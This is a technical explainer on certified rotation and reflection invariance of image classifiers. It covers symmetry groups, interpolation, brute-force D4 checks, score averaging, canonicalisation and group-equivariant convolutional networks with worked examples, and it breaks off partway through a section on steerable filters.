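# Certified invariance of image classifiers to rotation and reflection

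## What a certificate of rotation and reflection invariance says

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9, or "tumour" and "healthy tissue". It computes a score for every label and returns the one with the highest score. Nothing in that procedure ensures that a picture keeps its label when someone rotates or mirrors it. Henderson and Izquierdo (2018), in *Reflection Invariance*, gave photographs and their mirror images to an online recognition service, the Wolfram Language Image Identification Project. The service labelled one photograph of Tower Bridge "bascule", a kind of drawbridge, and its mirror image "church".

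The missing property is invariance: the output stays the same when the input is transformed. Write f for the classifier, x for the image and T for a transformation such as a quarter turn. Then f is invariant to T if

f(T(x)) = f(x).

Equivariance is the more general property that the output changes in a known, matching way:

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)),

where T′ is a transformation of the output that one can write down in advance. A network that draws the outline of a tumour should be equivariant, since the outline ought to turn with the slide. A network that only names the tumour should be invariant, which is the special case where T′ does nothing. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, argue that equivariance is the more useful property inside a network, because features that are already invariant no longer show whether the parts of an object stand in the right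 arrangement.

Invariance can apply to a classifier's scores or only to its label. If the scores stay the same, so does the label, but the label can also stay the same when rotating the image changes the scores, as long as the same class still has the highest score. Most certificates concern the label.

Transformations come in groups. A group, in this setting, is a set of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a member of the set, and in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. Four groups matter here:

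- C4 contains the turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
- D4 contains those four and four reflections (left to right, top to bottom, and across each diagonal), so eight transformations in all.
- SO(2) contains the rotations of the plane by every angle.
- O(2) contains all of those rotations together with all reflections.

*General E(2)* (Weiler and Cesa, 2019) defines O(2) as the set of 2 × 2 matrices O for which OᵀO is the identity, which are exactly the linear maps that preserve lengths. An image's orbit under a group is the set of all images that the group's transformations produce from it. Under D4, an orbit has at most eight members, and fewer if the image is symmetric. For example, the orbit of a blank square contains only the blank square. A classifier that is invariant to a group gives the same label to every image in an orbit.

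### Moving pixels and computing them

On paper C4 is just a small part of SO(2). On a pixel grid the two behave quite differently. Here is an image of nine pixels, with a letter for each brightness value, then the same image after a quarter turn counterclockwise and after a left-right flip:

```
original     quarter turn     flip
a b c        c f i            c b a
d e f        b e h            f e d
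g h i        a d g            i h g
```

All nine values are still there, in new places. The computer has done no arithmetic on them, so this step can't introduce rounding error. The same is true for every member of D4 on any square image.

A turn by 30 degrees has no such rearrangement. Software computes it backwards: for each pixel of the new image, it works out which point of the old image lands there. Put the origin at the centre pixel e, with x pointing right and y pointing up. For a counterclockwise turn by an angle θ, the new pixel at (x, y) takes its value from the old image at

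x₀ = x cos θ + y sin θ,
y₀ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

The pixel in the middle of the right-hand column is at (1, 0). With θ = 90°, the formula moves it to (0, −1), the exact position of h, as in the grid above. With θ = 30°, the formula moves it to about (0.87, −0.5), between e, f, h and i, where there is no pixel.

The usual way to fill the gap is bilinear interpolation, a weighted mean of the four neighbours. If the point lies a fraction u of the way from the left pair of neighbours to the right pair, and a fraction v of the way from the lower pair to the upper pair, the value is

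(1−u)(1−v)·lower left + u(1−v)·lower right + (1−u)v·upper left + uv·upper right.

Here u is 0.87 and v is 0.5, so the new pixel is 0.07h + 0.43i + 0.07e + 0.43f. If f is white (1) and its neighbours are black (0), the new pixel is grey (0.43), a value that the original image did not contain.

Software also differs in how it fills the corners of a rotated picture. The new corner at (1, 1) draws on the point (1.37, 0.37), which lies outside the original. *TSS* (2020), a paper on statistical certificates, sets every such point to zero. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the nearest pixels fade out, which gives 0.23c + 0.40f. On an all-white image, the first rule turns the corner black and the second turns it light grey, so a proof about one of these rotations does not apply to the other.

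In their main text, Cohen and colleagues give the centre of rotation as n/2 for pixels numbered 1 to n, but the true centre is (n+1)/2. As printed, their formula moves one line of pixels off the grid at every quarter turn. The formula in their appendix avoids this by measuring coordinates from the centre.

Interpolated rotations also lose their group structure, because two in a row do not generally equal a single rotation by the summed angle, as *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) illustrates. "Invariant to SO(2)" therefore applies to an ideal, continuous image. For stored images, the claim has to specify the angles and the interpolation rule.

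### Four choices behind every claim

A certificate is a proof that a classifier assigns the same label under every transformation in a stated set. Certificates can differ in four respects, and published claims do not always include all four. In the examples below, "image 17" stands for any single test image.

| What varies | One kind of claim | The other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Images covered | One image: "The network gives image 17 the same label after every quarter turn." | All images: "The network gives any 33 × 33 image the same label after every quarter turn." |
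| Transformations covered | A finite set: "Image 17 keeps its label under all eight members of D4." | A range: "Image 17 keeps its label at every angle from −10° to 10°." |
| Property of the label | Unchanged: "Image 17 has one label, right or wrong, at every angle from −10° to 10°." | Correct: "Image 17 shows a ship, and the network labels it 'ship' at every angle from −10° to 10°." |
| Assurance | Certain: "No angle from −10° to 10° changes the label of image 17." | With stated confidence: "Image 17 passed for −10° to 10°, by a procedure that passes a bad image at most once in 1,000 runs." |

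Most published verification methods analyse one image at a time, as Cohen and colleagues do, and the resulting proof does not extend to other images. A claim about all images has to come from the design of the network, as in group-equivariant networks, whose layers share weights across the transformations of a group.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that one can certify invariance over finitely many transformed images by brute force, generating every image, running the network on each and comparing the labels. A range of angles produces uncountably many images, so certifying it requires a different method.

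An unchanged label may still be wrong. In Henderson and Izquierdo's test, a classifier labeled the Palace of Westminster "fire truck" in both orientations at one image size, so its prediction was invariant to reflection but incorrect. A classifier that labeled every image "ship" would qualify for the strongest possible invariance certificate.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) contrasts deterministic verification, whose analysis is always correct, with the probabilistic guarantees of randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier by its majority vote over randomly perturbed inputs. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, defines the confidence in a probabilistic guarantee by how reliably the procedure refuses false certificates. If some allowed change to the image alters the label, the procedure must refuse the certificate with probability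 at least 1 − α, where α is a small number fixed beforehand. With an α of 0.001, someone who ran the procedure on 1,000 images, each with a rotation that changes its label, could expect about one false certificate. This α does not mean that a particular certified image has a 99.9% chance of being safe.

### Proofs, tests and certified accuracy

Suppose an engineer rotates an image to every whole degree from −30 to 30 and the classifier gives the same label all 61 times. This test is useful because a single changed label would have disproved invariance, but it doesn't show which label the classifier gives at angles in between, such as 12.5 degrees.

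Balunović and colleagues give a numerical example of how a bound fitted to samples can fail. They tracked the brightness of one pixel as a handwritten digit rotated from 0 to 45 degrees, sampled it at five angles, and fitted a straight line that stayed below all five values. At angles they had not sampled, the line rose above the true brightness by at least 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. A verifier that relied on that line would have checked the wrong set of images. They fixed the line by lowering it by a proven bound on how far it could exceed the true brightness.

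A method is sound if it never certifies a false property. Using the unrepaired line would make a method unsound, as would treating sampled angles as if they were the whole range. A sound method may still fail to certify an image for which the property holds, but this is a less serious flaw. Li and colleagues call a method complete if it fails to certify an image only when a counterexample exists, and incomplete otherwise.

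Cohen and colleagues' experiments show how much incompleteness can matter. Their test network correctly labelled 98 of 100 upright images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then ran DeepG, Balunović and colleagues' verifier, over rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. DeepG certified 86 images when the range was split into 6-degree pieces and all 98 when it was split into 1-degree pieces. The network was the same in both runs, so the 12 missing certificates were due to loose bounds rather than a fault in the classifier.

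A failed proof doesn't show that any transformation changes the label, so it helps to also run an attack, which searches for one that does. Li and colleagues explain that attacks overestimate robustness and proofs underestimate it, so the true value lies between the two estimates. The gap is sometimes small. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Balunović and colleagues report a successful attack on 10.8% of images and a proof for 87.8%, which leaves 1.4% undecided.

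Certified accuracy, the standard summary of such results, is the share of test images for which there is a proof that the classifier gives the correct label under every transformation in the stated set. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of untransformed images with the correct label, because an image that the classifier already gets wrong cannot count.

The certified share depends on which images are counted in the total. Balunović and colleagues first discarded every image that the network misclassified without rotation, so their 87.8% is a share of the remaining images. Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on networks supplied by Balunović and colleagues, with the same 10-degree range, and divided by all 100 test images. They report 65%, with a clean accuracy of 74%. Since 65 out of 74 is 87.8%, the two figures appear to describe the same performance. The 65% is certified accuracy as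 defined above, while the 87.8% is the figure to use for how often a correct answer survives rotation. Readers comparing results across papers have to check which of the two each paper reports.

### When a turn or a flip changes the true label

Invariance is the right requirement for some images. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) note in *Using and Abusing Equivariance* that the orientation of tissue under a microscope is arbitrary, so a diagnosis that varies with it is a cause for uncertainty. Weiler and Cesa list both biomedical and satellite images as having no preferred orientation.

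Rotating a digit can change its correct label. A 0 or an 8 looks the same after a half turn, but a 6 becomes a 9. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) derives the minimum error of an invariant classifier in such cases. The classifier must give every image in an orbit the same label, so it does best by choosing the most probable label in that orbit. It then misclassifies every image in the orbit that has a different label. Adding up these errors over all orbits gives a lower bound on the error rate, however the classifier is trained. Printed sixes and nines share orbits, and each digit makes up a tenth of the data, so a D4-invariant network must get at least 10% of all digits wrong.

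The network that Wang and colleagues trained did slightly better than that, with 92.5% correct overall, perhaps because in some fonts an upside-down 9 is not quite a 6. An ordinary network reached 96.6%. As predicted, the loss was concentrated in the sixes and nines. The invariant network got 63% of the sixes and 76% of the nines right, against about 95% and 96% for the ordinary one. With handwritten digits, reflections also lowered accuracy. A flipped 2 resembles a 5, and accuracy on the twos dropped from 98.6% to 91.8%. A quarter turn followed by a flip can also make a 4 look like a 7, or a 7 like a 4.

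A certificate of D4 invariance for the printed-digit network would be sound, but it would also prove that the network cannot tell a 6 from a 9, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. "Correct under every transformation" makes sense only for transformations that preserve the true label. The MNIST experiments above meet this condition by stopping at 30 degrees.

Mirroring is subtler, because many photographs contain cues that distinguish them from their mirror images. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to tell Instagram photographs of people from their mirror images. The network was right 80% of the time, or 74% when trained on photographs without text, compared with 50% for guessing. Besides text, the cues included the side on which a shirt collar buttons and the hand that holds a guitar's neck. Most of these cues do not affect the label, since a mirrored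 guitarist is still a guitarist, but they do when the task is to read a word or to tell a left hand from a right one.

Other transformed pictures never occur in the data, such as an upside-down 4 in Wang and colleagues' example. They call this case extrinsic. Invariance contradicts no true label there, and earlier work had found that it can even improve accuracy, but they show that it can also do harm. In their smallest example, a plane perfectly separates four points in space into their two classes. A linear classifier that must be invariant to reflection in that plane can classify at most three of the four points correctly.

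## Checking all eight quarter turns and flips

D4 has only eight members, so the brute-force check described earlier needs just eight runs of the classifier for each image. If all eight labels agree, the classifier is proven invariant on that image; otherwise, at least one version is a counterexample, so no image is left undecided. The method works with any classifier, even one behind a web service whose inner workings are hidden. One check also covers the whole orbit, since applying a quarter turn or flip to any of the eight images produces another of the same eight.

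The result for one image does not carry over to the next. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran a check of this kind on MobileNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They compared each of 100,000 test photographs with three mirrored versions: left to right, top to bottom, and both at once, which is a half turn. The label stayed the same in all three versions for 32.8% of the photographs. MobileNet labels 70.7% of them correctly, so at least 37.9% had a correct label that some reflection changed. Two of the three versions are upside down, which ordinary photographs rarely are, so a left-right flip alone probably changes fewer labels than these figures suggest.

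### Averaging the scores

A small change to the classifier gives invariance for every image at once. Run it on all eight versions, average the scores class by class, and return the class with the highest average. Cornish (2024), in *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories*, calls such methods symmetrisation: they modify an unconstrained network from outside instead of constraining its layers. If s(x) is the list of scores for image x, the averaged scores are

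s̄(x) = ⅛ · Σ s(T(x)), summed over all eight T in D4.

To prove invariance, take any member R of D4 and put the image R(x) into the formula:

s̄(R(x)) = ⅛ · Σ s(T(R(x))).

Each term now contains "R, then T", which is also a member of D4 because D4 is a group. Different choices of T give different combinations, since undoing R recovers T. As T runs through the eight members, "R, then T" therefore also runs through all eight, once each. The second sum has the same terms as the first in a different order, so s̄(R(x)) = s̄(x).

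The proof works for any s, even a network with random weights, but the transformations must form a group. Averaging over only the original and one quarter turn would not work, because a picture that has already been turned once would contribute the 90° and 180° versions of the original instead. The proof also doesn't extend to twelve turns in steps of 30°, because two interpolated turns in a row don't equal one larger turn.

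Here is an example with two classes and made-up scores. Each cell gives the score for "ship" and then the score for "plane".

| Version that the classifier receives | Picture as taken | Same picture after a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 2.0 |
| Turned 90° | 1.0, 2.0 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Turned 180° | 2.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 2.0 |
| Turned 270° | 0.5, 2.0 | 3.0, 1.0 |
| Flipped left to right | 3.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 2.0 |
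| Flipped top to bottom | 1.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 |
| Flipped across the falling diagonal | 0.5, 1.0 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| Flipped across the rising diagonal | 1.5, 2.0 | 1.5, 1.0 |
| **Average** | **1.75, 1.5** | **1.75, 1.5** |

In the first row, the classifier on its own labels the original picture a ship and the rotated one a plane. The averaged classifier labels both a ship.

In the example, a majority vote over the eight labels would be a tie, because four versions are labelled "ship" and four "plane". If the software breaks ties by using the label of the picture as submitted, it returns "ship" for the original and "plane" for the turned picture, so the result is no longer invariant. A safe rule depends only on the classes, such as choosing whichever tied class comes first in the list. The same rule works for tied averages. Near-ties between averages can also break invariance, because adding the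 same eight numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

### What averaging costs

An averaged classifier needs eight forward passes for every prediction. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, study whether fewer would be enough. They allow any fixed weights on the transformations that add up to 1, and count the nonzero ones. They show that exact symmetry requires a nonzero weight on every member of the group once the functions being averaged are varied enough. For D4 acting on pixels, their bound shows that the set of all polynomials of degree up to eight in the pixel values is varied enough.

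The proof uses representation theory, but an artificial classifier shows why the average must include all eight versions of a picture. Suppose the score for some class is 1 for a single lopsided picture p and 0 for every other picture. Each T in D4 turns one version of p back into p. The averaged score of that version is the weight on T, because the other seven transformations produce pictures that score 0. Invariance requires all eight versions of p to have the same averaged score, so each weight must be 1/8.

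Approximate symmetry can require far fewer transformations than exact symmetry. Tahmasebi and Weber measure asymmetry by the squared difference between a function's values at an image and at its transformed version, averaged over images and transformations. They prove that about (8/3) · ln|G| / ε transformations are enough to shrink this average to a fraction ε of its original size, where |G| is the number of members of the group. For a group with a million members and an ε of 0.1, that is fewer than 370. For D4, the same formula gives 55, so using all eight takes less computation and is exact. Approximate symmetry also isn't a certificate of the kind defined above, because it limits only an average over images, and the label of any single image may still change.

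### Choosing a standard orientation

Tahmasebi and Weber consider only weights that are the same for every image. If the choice of transformation may depend on the image, one forward pass is enough. In this approach, called canonicalisation, the software brings every image into a standard orientation before classifying it. Cornish traces its use in machine learning to work by Kaba and colleagues in 2023.

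For D4, a simple rule is to write out the pixel values of all eight versions row by row and keep the version whose list comes first in numerical order, comparing one pixel at a time. Take this picture of four pixels:

```
3 1
2 5
```

Its eight versions read 3125, 1532, 5213, 2351, 1352, 2531, 3215 and 5123. The smallest is 1352, the left-right flip, and the classifier receives only that one. Submitting any other version of the picture produces the same eight lists, so the classifier receives the same input and gives the same label.

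Ties are harmless here, because two versions with identical lists are identical pictures. They can cause problems under other rules. For example, if the software turns the brightest corner to the top left, a picture with two equally bright corners has no standard orientation unless a further rule breaks the tie.

Canonicalisation has the drawback that a small change to the picture can abruptly change the output. Making one pixel slightly brighter may change which list comes first, and the classifier then receives the picture in another orientation and may give it another label. Averaged scores don't jump like this if the original scores change smoothly. Frame averaging, which Cornish also describes, is a compromise between canonicalisation and full averaging that reduces the computation needed for a large group.

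### Does built-in invariance do better?

Averaging after training gives the same guarantee as building averaging into the network from the start, but the resulting classifiers may differ in accuracy or in how much data they need. Another option is augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, preprint, June 2026) compares these options on an artificial task.

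The inputs are points in a flat ring, not images. Going around the ring, the label alternates between 1 and 0, with n sectors of each, so a turn by 1/n of a circle changes no label. Adly used seven values of n from 1 to 12 and gave 5% of the points a wrong label. All the networks had the same 1,185 adjustable numbers:

- The equivariant network averages its output over the n turned copies of a point, in training and in use.
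- The plain network receives each point once.
- The regularised network is a plain one with a penalty on large weights.
- The wrong-group network averages over n copies, but the step between them is 0.7 times the correct one.
- The augmented network averages over the n correct copies in training, but receives a single copy in use.

For each network, Adly looked for the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. With n = 12, the equivariant network needed 400 training points and the plain one needed 6,400. In theory, the saving should be proportional to n. Adly describes how the saving grows with n by an "exchange rate", which is 1 if doubling n doubles the saving, and estimates it at 1.28.

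That estimate is fragile. In a smaller rerun with new random seeds, the two networks needed 1,600 and 3,200 points at n = 12, and the rate fell to 0.47. The most conservative 95% interval runs from −0.63 to 1.72, so the data don't show that the saving grows with n. Adly calls the study exploratory and discloses choosing the main measure after seeing the first results.

At n = 8, the wrong-group network needed 6,400 points, compared with 1,600 for the plain network. Adly describes the finding that a wrong symmetry is worse than none as the firmest result. However, the interval cited for it compares the wrong-group network with the equivariant one. The interval for the comparison with the plain network includes zero.

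In the rerun, the augmented network did not reach 80% for any n above 3. Adly then also averaged its output over the n copies in use. With this change, its accuracy was identical to the equivariant network's after every pass through the training data in all 245 pairs of runs.

When the augmented network averages its outputs in use, it matches the equivariant network because training also averaged those outputs before comparing them with the label, so both networks trained identically. This may also explain why the augmented network failed without averaging, since training never required its output for a single copy to be right. Augmentation more commonly compares the output for each copy with the label separately. That would generally produce a different network, although averaging its outputs would still make it invariant.

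Adly restricts the equivalence to networks that average only their final output. Averaging the output of an ordinary network does not reproduce the inner layers of a group-equivariant one. The certificate's proof, which reorders the sum, applies to any of these networks once its output is averaged.

### Rotations that copy the nearest pixel

Finite checking also works for a whole range of angles if the software rotates pictures with a crude enough method, such as nearest-neighbour interpolation. This method copies the closest old pixel instead of mixing four, as bilinear interpolation does.

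As the angle grows, the point of the old image that lands on a given new pixel moves along a circle around the centre. The new pixel copies the same pixel of the old image until that point crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. A circle crosses finitely many such lines, and an image has finitely many pixels, so the picture changes at finitely many angles. Nouvel and Rémila, in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, call these hinge angles. Between two neighbouring hinge angles, every rotation produces the same picture.

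An image of nine pixels is small enough to work out by hand. The middle pixel of the right-hand column draws on the point (cos θ, −sin θ), which crosses a halfway line at 30° and at 60°. The corner pixels are further out and cross at about 24.3° and 65.7°. The first quarter turn therefore contains these pictures:

```
0–24.3°   24.3–30°   30–60°   60–65.7°   65.7–90°
a b c     b b f      b c f    b f f      c f i
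d e f     d e f      a e i    b e h      b e h
g h i     d h h      d g h    d d h      a d g
```

The last picture is the exact quarter turn, and the pattern repeats after it. A full circle has 16 hinge angles and 16 pictures between them, so 16 forward passes cover every angle except the hinge angles. The result at a hinge angle depends on how the software rounds a half. If it always rounds up, two of the four affected pixels change at the hinge angle and two change just after it, which adds another 16 pictures.

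A larger image of n × n pixels has roughly 0.77n³ different hinge angles. A pixel at distance r from the centre crosses about 2r vertical and 2r horizontal lines, each twice, which makes 8r crossings in a full circle. The average distance from the centre is about 0.38n, so all n² pixels together make about 3.06n³ crossings. Pixels a quarter turn apart cross at the same angles, as Nouvel and Rémila note, so the number of different angles is about a quarter of that. A 28 × 28 handwritten digit therefore has roughly 17,000 hinge angles in a full circle, or 2,800 for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

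Pei and colleagues turned this idea into a verifier called VeriVis. For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, they list at most 95,496 angles to test for images 224 pixels wide and 225,552 for images 299 pixels wide. The rough count above is within 1% of both. Their introduction gives the smaller number for the larger image, apparently by mistake. The list depends only on the size of the image, so the same list works for every picture of that size and every classifier.

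VeriVis took about 12 minutes per image to check this 4-degree range on VGG-19, a large network at the time, using a laptop with a graphics processor. At that speed, a full circle would take about 18 hours per image. The six photograph classifiers that VeriVis tested also failed often. An average of between about 8,800 and 45,600 of the listed angles changed the label across ten photographs, depending on the network.

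This method doesn't work with bilinear interpolation, because the weights change continuously with the angle. For example, when the nine-pixel image with f white and the rest black turns from 0° to 30°, nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps the middle pixel on the right white until 30°. With bilinear interpolation, that pixel's brightness at angle θ is cos θ · (1 − sin θ), which falls continuously from 1 to 0.43, so no finite list covers all the pictures.

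Rounding the brightness to the usual 256 levels would make the list finite again, but that one pixel would then change about 145 times before the rotation reached 30°. The angles of those changes would also depend on the picture, so each picture would need its own list. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* accordingly describes enumeration as infeasible for bilinear interpolation.

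## Networks built to be invariant to quarter turns and flips

Averaging over D4 makes a classifier invariant by running the whole network on eight versions of the picture. A group-equivariant network instead holds the turned and mirrored copies inside its layers. Cohen and Welling built such networks for two groups, p4 and p4m. The group p4 contains every combination of a whole-pixel shift and a turn from C4, while p4m is larger because it combines the shifts with all members of D4.

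These networks build on the ordinary convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The grid of sums is called a feature map. Because the weights are the same at every position, shifting the picture shifts the feature map.

Turning the picture has a less simple effect, because a filter that responds to an upright corner responds differently to a corner lying on its side. Cohen and Welling show that the map of a turned picture is the turned version of the map that the original picture gives when the filter is turned the opposite way. A layer that applies a filter in all four orientations therefore produces the same four maps for both pictures, except that the turned picture's maps are turned and in a different order.

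### One filter in four orientations

Here is a 3 × 3 filter with made-up weights, followed by its copies after one, two and three counterclockwise quarter turns:

```
0°        90°       180°      270°
0 1 0     0 2 0     0 0 0     0 0 0
0 1 2     1 1 0     2 1 0     0 1 1
0 0 0     0 0 0     0 1 0     0 2 0
```

The picture has sixteen pixels and shows a small corner:

```
original     after a quarter turn
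0 1 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 1 1 0      0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0      1 1 0 0
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
```

The filter fits into this picture at four positions, so each copy gives a map of 2 × 2 numbers. At the upper left, the 0° copy gives 1·1 + 1·1 + 2·1 = 4. The full output is:

```
filter copy             0°     90°    180°   270°

original                4 1    3 2    1 3    2 1
                        1 1    2 2    0 0    0 0

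after a quarter turn    1 0    1 1    2 2    3 0
                        2 0    4 1    3 2    1 0
```

Turning the original 0° map a quarter turn counterclockwise gives a map with 1 1 in the top row and 4 1 in the bottom row, which is the 90° map of the turned picture. Every other map also turns and moves to the next orientation, and the 270° map moves to the 0° slot. The maps are therefore equivariant, as defined earlier.

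A p4m layer has eight copies of each filter, four of them mirrored. Flipping the picture mirrors the feature maps and swaps them in pairs. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018), which applies these networks to tissue images, summarizes the change to an ordinary network as grouping its channels in fours or eights.

### The proof for one layer

Write f(y) for the brightness of pixel y and ψ for the filter, with weight zero outside its 3 × 3 square. A member g of p4 turns by some s in C4 and then shifts by some t. The layer has one output for each g:

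F(g) = Σ f(y) · ψ(g⁻¹y), summed over all pixels y.

The formula undoes the shift and the turn to find the weight over pixel y. F(g) is therefore the response of the filter in orientation s at position t. For colour pictures, the sum also runs over the colour channels.

Now turn the picture by u. Its brightness at y is f(u⁻¹y), so the new output is

F′(g) = Σ f(u⁻¹y) · ψ(g⁻¹y).

Rename the pixels by writing y = uz. Since u moves pixels onto pixels, z runs through all of them once, just as y did, and

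F′(g) = Σ f(z) · ψ(g⁻¹uz) = Σ f(z) · ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹z) = F(u⁻¹g).

The new output at g is the old output at u⁻¹g, with position and orientation both turned back by u. In the example, the 4 at the lower left of the 90° map came from the upper left of the 0° map. As with averaged scores, the proof only reorders a sum and doesn't depend on the values of the weights.

### Later layers

The second layer receives four maps where the first received a picture, so its filters need weights for every orientation as well as every position:

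F₂(g) = Σ F₁(h) · ψ(g⁻¹h), summed over all h in the group.

The same proof applies with h in place of y. Software makes a turned copy of such a filter by turning each of its four planes of weights and shifting the planes by one orientation.

The second step is easy to overlook. Suppose a filter covers a single position and subtracts the next orientation's response from its own. At the upper left of the original picture, the first layer gave 4, 3, 1 and 2, so the filter's four copies give 4 − 3 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 − 4 = −2. After the quarter turn, the same spot is at the lower left with the values 2, 4, 3 and 1, and the outputs are −2, 1, 2 and −1, which are the same numbers shifted one place. If the planes were not shifted between copies, all four copies would subtract the 90° map from the 0° map, and their shared output would change from 1 to −2.

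Between convolutions, networks apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a function doesn't depend on where a number stands, so it commutes with moving the numbers around. The result for the whole stack follows layer by layer. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are equivariant layers and u· stands for the turn, then

Φ₂(Φ₁(u·f)) = Φ₂(u·Φ₁(f)) = u·Φ₂(Φ₁(f)),

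and repeating the step covers any number of layers.

Cohen and Welling argued that the layers inside a network should be equivariant, and they tested this on rotated handwritten digits. Their p4 network, which kept the orientations until the last layer, misclassified 2.28% of the test digits. A version that kept only the strongest orientation after every layer misclassified 3.21%, and an ordinary network misclassified 5.03%. The proof of invariance applies equally to both p4 versions, so keeping the orientations improved accuracy but did not strengthen the guarantee.

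The copies require more computation. Luu, Luu and Thang (2026), in *GC-LIF*, count 18.29 million multiplications for a small p4 network and 4.63 million for an ordinary one with about as many adjustable numbers. The p4 network therefore uses 3.95 times as many multiplications, almost exactly as many as running the ordinary network on all four turns and averaging the results.

### Pooling over orientations and positions

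The last convolutional layer still produces maps that turn with the picture. To obtain an invariant number, the network keeps the largest response among the orientations at each position, then averages over the positions:

z = mean over t of (maximum over s of F(t, s)).

The example shows what happens if either step is missing.

| Pooling | Original | After a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only (one average per orientation) | 1.75, 2.25, 1, 0.75 | 0.75, 1.75, 2.25, 1 |
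| Orientations only (one maximum per position) | 4 3 over 2 2 | 3 2 over 4 2 |
| Both | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The final layers, which compute the class scores, normally give each incoming number its own weight. If the network pools only over positions or only over orientations, turning or flipping the image gives these layers the same numbers in a different order, which can change the label. If it pools over both, their input stays the same, so they need no symmetry of their own.

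Averaging over orientations would be just as invariant as taking the maximum. Cohen and Welling's digit network seems to need no final pooling over positions. If its convolutions add no padding, seven layers and one pooling step shrink the 28 × 28 image to a single position, which stays in place when the image turns about its centre. A network that outlines tumours pools only over orientations, because its output should turn with the slide.

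### Conditions for exact invariance

The proof depends on the following conditions, and a real network can violate any of them:

- **Grid.** The turn or flip carries the pixel grid of every layer onto itself. For quarter turns the picture has to be square. Layers that move more than one pixel at a time may break this condition, depending on the image size.
- **Padding.** Any border that a layer adds has the same width on all four sides, and its values turn with the picture. A border of zeros qualifies.
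- **Filters.** All copies come from one set of weights, turned or mirrored exactly, with the orientation planes moved along in every layer after the first.
- **Nonlinearities.** They act on each number separately, and in the same way at every position and orientation.
- **Other parameters.** Each group of four or eight maps shares one bias, the constant that a layer adds to its sums. If the network rescales its maps, the scale is shared too.
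- **Windows.** Where a layer pools or compares numbers within small windows, the transformation carries whole windows onto whole windows.
- **Output.** The network pools over orientations and positions before its unrestricted final layers.

Padding can break the invariance. If the software adds a row of zeros below the picture and a column of zeros to its right, but nothing on the other two sides, the filter now fits at nine positions. The pooled value z is then 1.44 for the original picture and 2.33 after a half turn. It is still 1.44 after a counterclockwise quarter turn, so testing that turn alone would not reveal the mistake.

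Luu and colleagues describe a programming error with the opposite pattern. If a later layer turns its filter in the wrong direction, it remains exactly equivariant to half turns, which are the same in both directions, but not to turns of 90° or 270°. Testing every member of the group catches both mistakes.

Luu and colleagues study spiking networks, whose units accumulate input over several time steps and emit a pulse when the total reaches a threshold. Between steps, part of the total leaks away. They prove that their network is equivariant for every input if and only if the threshold and the leak are equal at all places that the group exchanges. Sharing these parameters across orientations is not enough if they also vary from pixel to pixel. When the researchers let both parameters differ between orientations by 1%, 6.8% of the pulses disagreed by the third block of layers.

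### What training can and cannot change

The proof holds for any weights, so it applies before, during and after training. Training adjusts the single set of weights behind each filter, and the software regenerates the copies from that set. The guarantee would no longer hold if someone expanded the copies into an ordinary network and continued training them separately.

Experiments by Luu and colleagues support this. They trained networks on upright pictures only and tested them on all four quarter turns. An ordinary network had 99.2% accuracy on upright MNIST digits and 43.2% on average over the four turns. A non-spiking p4 network had 97.86% accuracy on both. Adding turned pictures to the training data changed the accuracy of the p4 networks by less than half a percentage point. In theory it should have no effect, because an invariant network has the same error on a picture in every orientation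 and so learns the same from each.

As with averaged scores, rounding is the one remaining reason the software can depart from the proof, because turning a picture changes the order in which a convolution adds its products. In a spiking network, a rounding difference can push a unit over its threshold. In the trained spiking networks, up to 8.5 pulses in 100,000 differed between a picture and its turned or mirrored version. Luu and colleagues compared the labels on two datasets and found no changes. In an untrained network, they traced such differences to one flipped pulse among about two million, which disappeared when they repeated the calculation with more digits.

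Some designers deliberately give up part of the symmetry in later layers. Weiler and Cesa note that edges in ordinary photographs point in all directions, while whole objects mostly stand upright. Their software therefore lets designers make the early layers equivariant to rotations and reflections, and the later ones to reflections only. The label such a network predicts is guaranteed to stay the same only under reflections, even though its early layers are also equivariant to rotations.

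### Steerable filters for finer angles

A turn by 45° moves pixels off the grid, so the renaming step in the proof fails, and a 3 × 3 filter has no exact 45° copy either. Steerable filters solve the problem of the copy. They do so by defining the filter as a formula instead of a grid of weights. The formula uses the distance r from the filter's centre and the direction φ, and consists of terms such as

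R(r) · cos(ℓφ) and R(r) · sin(ℓφ),

where R is a fixed profile and the whole number ℓ counts how often the term repeats around the circle. The network learns how much of each term to use. Turning the filter by θ replaces φ with φ − θ, and

cos(ℓ(φ − θ)) = cos(ℓθ) · cos(ℓφ) + sin(ℓθ) · sin(ℓφ).

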